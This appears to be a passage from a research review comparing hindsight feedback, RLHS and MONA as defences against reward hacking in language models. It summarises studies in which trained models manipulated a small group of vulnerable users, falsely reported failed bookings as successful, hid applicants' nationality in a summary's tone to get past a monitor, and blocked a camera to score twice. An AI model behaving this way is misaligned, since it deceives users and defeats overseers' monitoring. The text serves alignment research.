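Judging an output in hindsight removes the reward for a false promise only if the outcome reveals that the promise was false. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show what a chatbot can learn when feedback comes from users it can influence. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users in four settings.

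| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | support for a harmful wish | to encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | not hearing about an error | to claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | a good experience after taking it | to leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | agreement | to endorse extreme views |

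Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Feedback given in hindsight would probably have prevented the false claims about bookings, because the customer would have discovered by then that there was no ticket.

The advice setting is a harder case for supporters of hindsight, because users there already give feedback after experiencing a consequence. For instance, a user who is unsure whether to try smoking tries it, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation higher. Feedback based on the outcome after a day would reward the chatbot's advice, but waiting thirty years might lead to a severe penalty. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic if it applies to every user.

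They therefore also tested a mixed population of users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A test on typical users would miss this, as did standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, on which the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

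Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced harm in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second language model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

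Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed similar problems. The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but Williams and colleagues had no real users, so they could not measure how many people would reward it in practice.

### Rewarding steps by their prospects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that rewards should not depend on observed consequences at all. They are concerned with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps working together. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, changes what the system maximises at each step:

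ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step.

To give approval, the overseer judges how much the step improves the chance of success, without seeing what it leads to. The system can still carry out long plans, but training favours only steps that the overseer expects to help. A step that secretly prepares a later trick gets no extra reward, because the later reward doesn't count towards it.

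Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which was scored on those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests that poor programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

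In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model hid the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, then used the difference to decide. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationality labels. The swap did not affect the performance of the model trained with MONA, which did not use nationality.

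The third experiment used a small grid on which a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, gives the rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated this way and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

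### The price of giving up outcomes

MONA limits a system to plans whose value its overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA might never have learned it. Almost by definition, they expect systems trained with MONA to get less measured reward than those trained in the ordinary way, and in early 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time. They intend it for future systems whose plans people can no longer check.

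The method also does nothing to prevent single-step tricks, such as a chatbot gaining approval by flattering the overseer or exaggerating the benefits of its advice. In discussing *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues class flattery as a single-step problem. They prefer to treat it with measures such as better tools for evaluating responses, rather than with hindsight feedback, which they think risks multi-step tricks that are harder to detect.

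One of their tests supports this concern. They repeated the loan experiment, but based each summary's approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The first model soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because doing so led the second model to make the rewarded decision. This is the closest test of the idea behind *RLHS*, where a simulated customer also makes a choice after the chatbot has spoken. But the loan data rewarded the wrong behaviour, whereas the shopping score measured what the customer wanted. The test therefore shows that hindsight can lead to cheating when the outcome measure is faulty, but not that it always does.

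The other practical difficulty is finding a good overseer. The 99.9% success rate in the camera experiment came from perfect approval, which the researchers computed from the behaviour they wanted. Heath replaced it with approval from a simple model trained on examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. More training might have improved its performance or led it to cheat. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the approval worked.

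### How closely simulated users match real ones

Both sides rely on simulated people, and several studies from 2026 test how realistic such simulations are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in a customer-service test where a language model normally plays that role. The people and 31 simulators dealt with the same AI agent on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

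The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some features improved but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

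Simulated ratings of service quality were also too high. The test can instead check the outcome with a fixed rule, which compares the final database with the expected result, but its results often differed from people's judgments. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even in customer service, then, an outcome can be harder to define than a product feature such as a television's resolution.

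*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found similar gaps outside customer service, with large differences between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. It suggests combining simulators that capture different kinds of behaviour. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a simulator on written criticism as well as scores, which raised its average result on ten tests of human-like behaviour by 36%.

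In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the mismatch between simulated and real users to poor descriptions of the users. A simulator fills gaps in a description with assumptions, so it acts like a generic person. They had a language model describe a real user, compared the resulting simulation with the real conversation, and used the differences to revise the description. After ten rounds, a language model acting as judge rated the simulation's similarity to the real conversation at 6.10 out of 10, up from 3.41.

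A generic user is a particular problem for safety tests. If 2% of real users reward harmful encouragement but every simulated user behaves like the majority, the simulation will not reveal that a chatbot treats the 2% differently. These studies also mainly compare what people and simulators say in conversation and how they rate it. For *RLHS*, simulated customers must also make realistic choices and later regret the same ones real customers would. The study with 200 people is some evidence that the simulation was good enough for shopping, since training on simulated customers produced a chatbot that helped real ones. It does not show the same for medical or personal advice.

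### Where the two views part

The two teams agree more about measuring consequences than about training on them. Farquhar and colleagues judged the programs by an outcome, success on unseen tests, but kept those tests out of training. A measurement kept out of training can reveal that a system has learned to cheat, but a system trained on that measurement may learn to cheat on it too.

The line between measuring and training is not always sharp. A company that compares two versions of its AI tutor each year and keeps the one with better exam results is selecting only weakly on consequences. If it tried 1,000 versions and kept the best, it might well end up with one that does well for the wrong reasons, even though no version was trained on exam results.

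The methods also rely on different forecasts. Ordinary feedback uses the user's forecast, which the chatbot has just influenced. *RLHS* uses a world model that does not take the conversation as input, and MONA uses an overseer who judges each step in advance. In the television example, an overseer with the product table could have caught the false claim about B without simulating a purchase. Hindsight is more useful when even a careful expert cannot foresee the result, as when specialists disagree about which replies help a pupil learn. An overseer's approval is safer when the system may produce plans that the expert does not understand and the world model cannot simulate accurately.

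It also matters whether the system can affect the measurement. A shopping chatbot cannot change a television's resolution, but a tutor may be able to change who takes an exam. If pupils who would have failed drop the course, the pass rate among those who sit the exam rises, as in the earlier example, even though nobody has learned more maths. Training on that rate would reward the tutor for driving weak pupils away. The company could remove this reward by counting every pupil who started the course, but it would have to anticipate the problem. With MONA, teachers would not have to anticipate it, as long as they did not approve of replies that discourage pupils.
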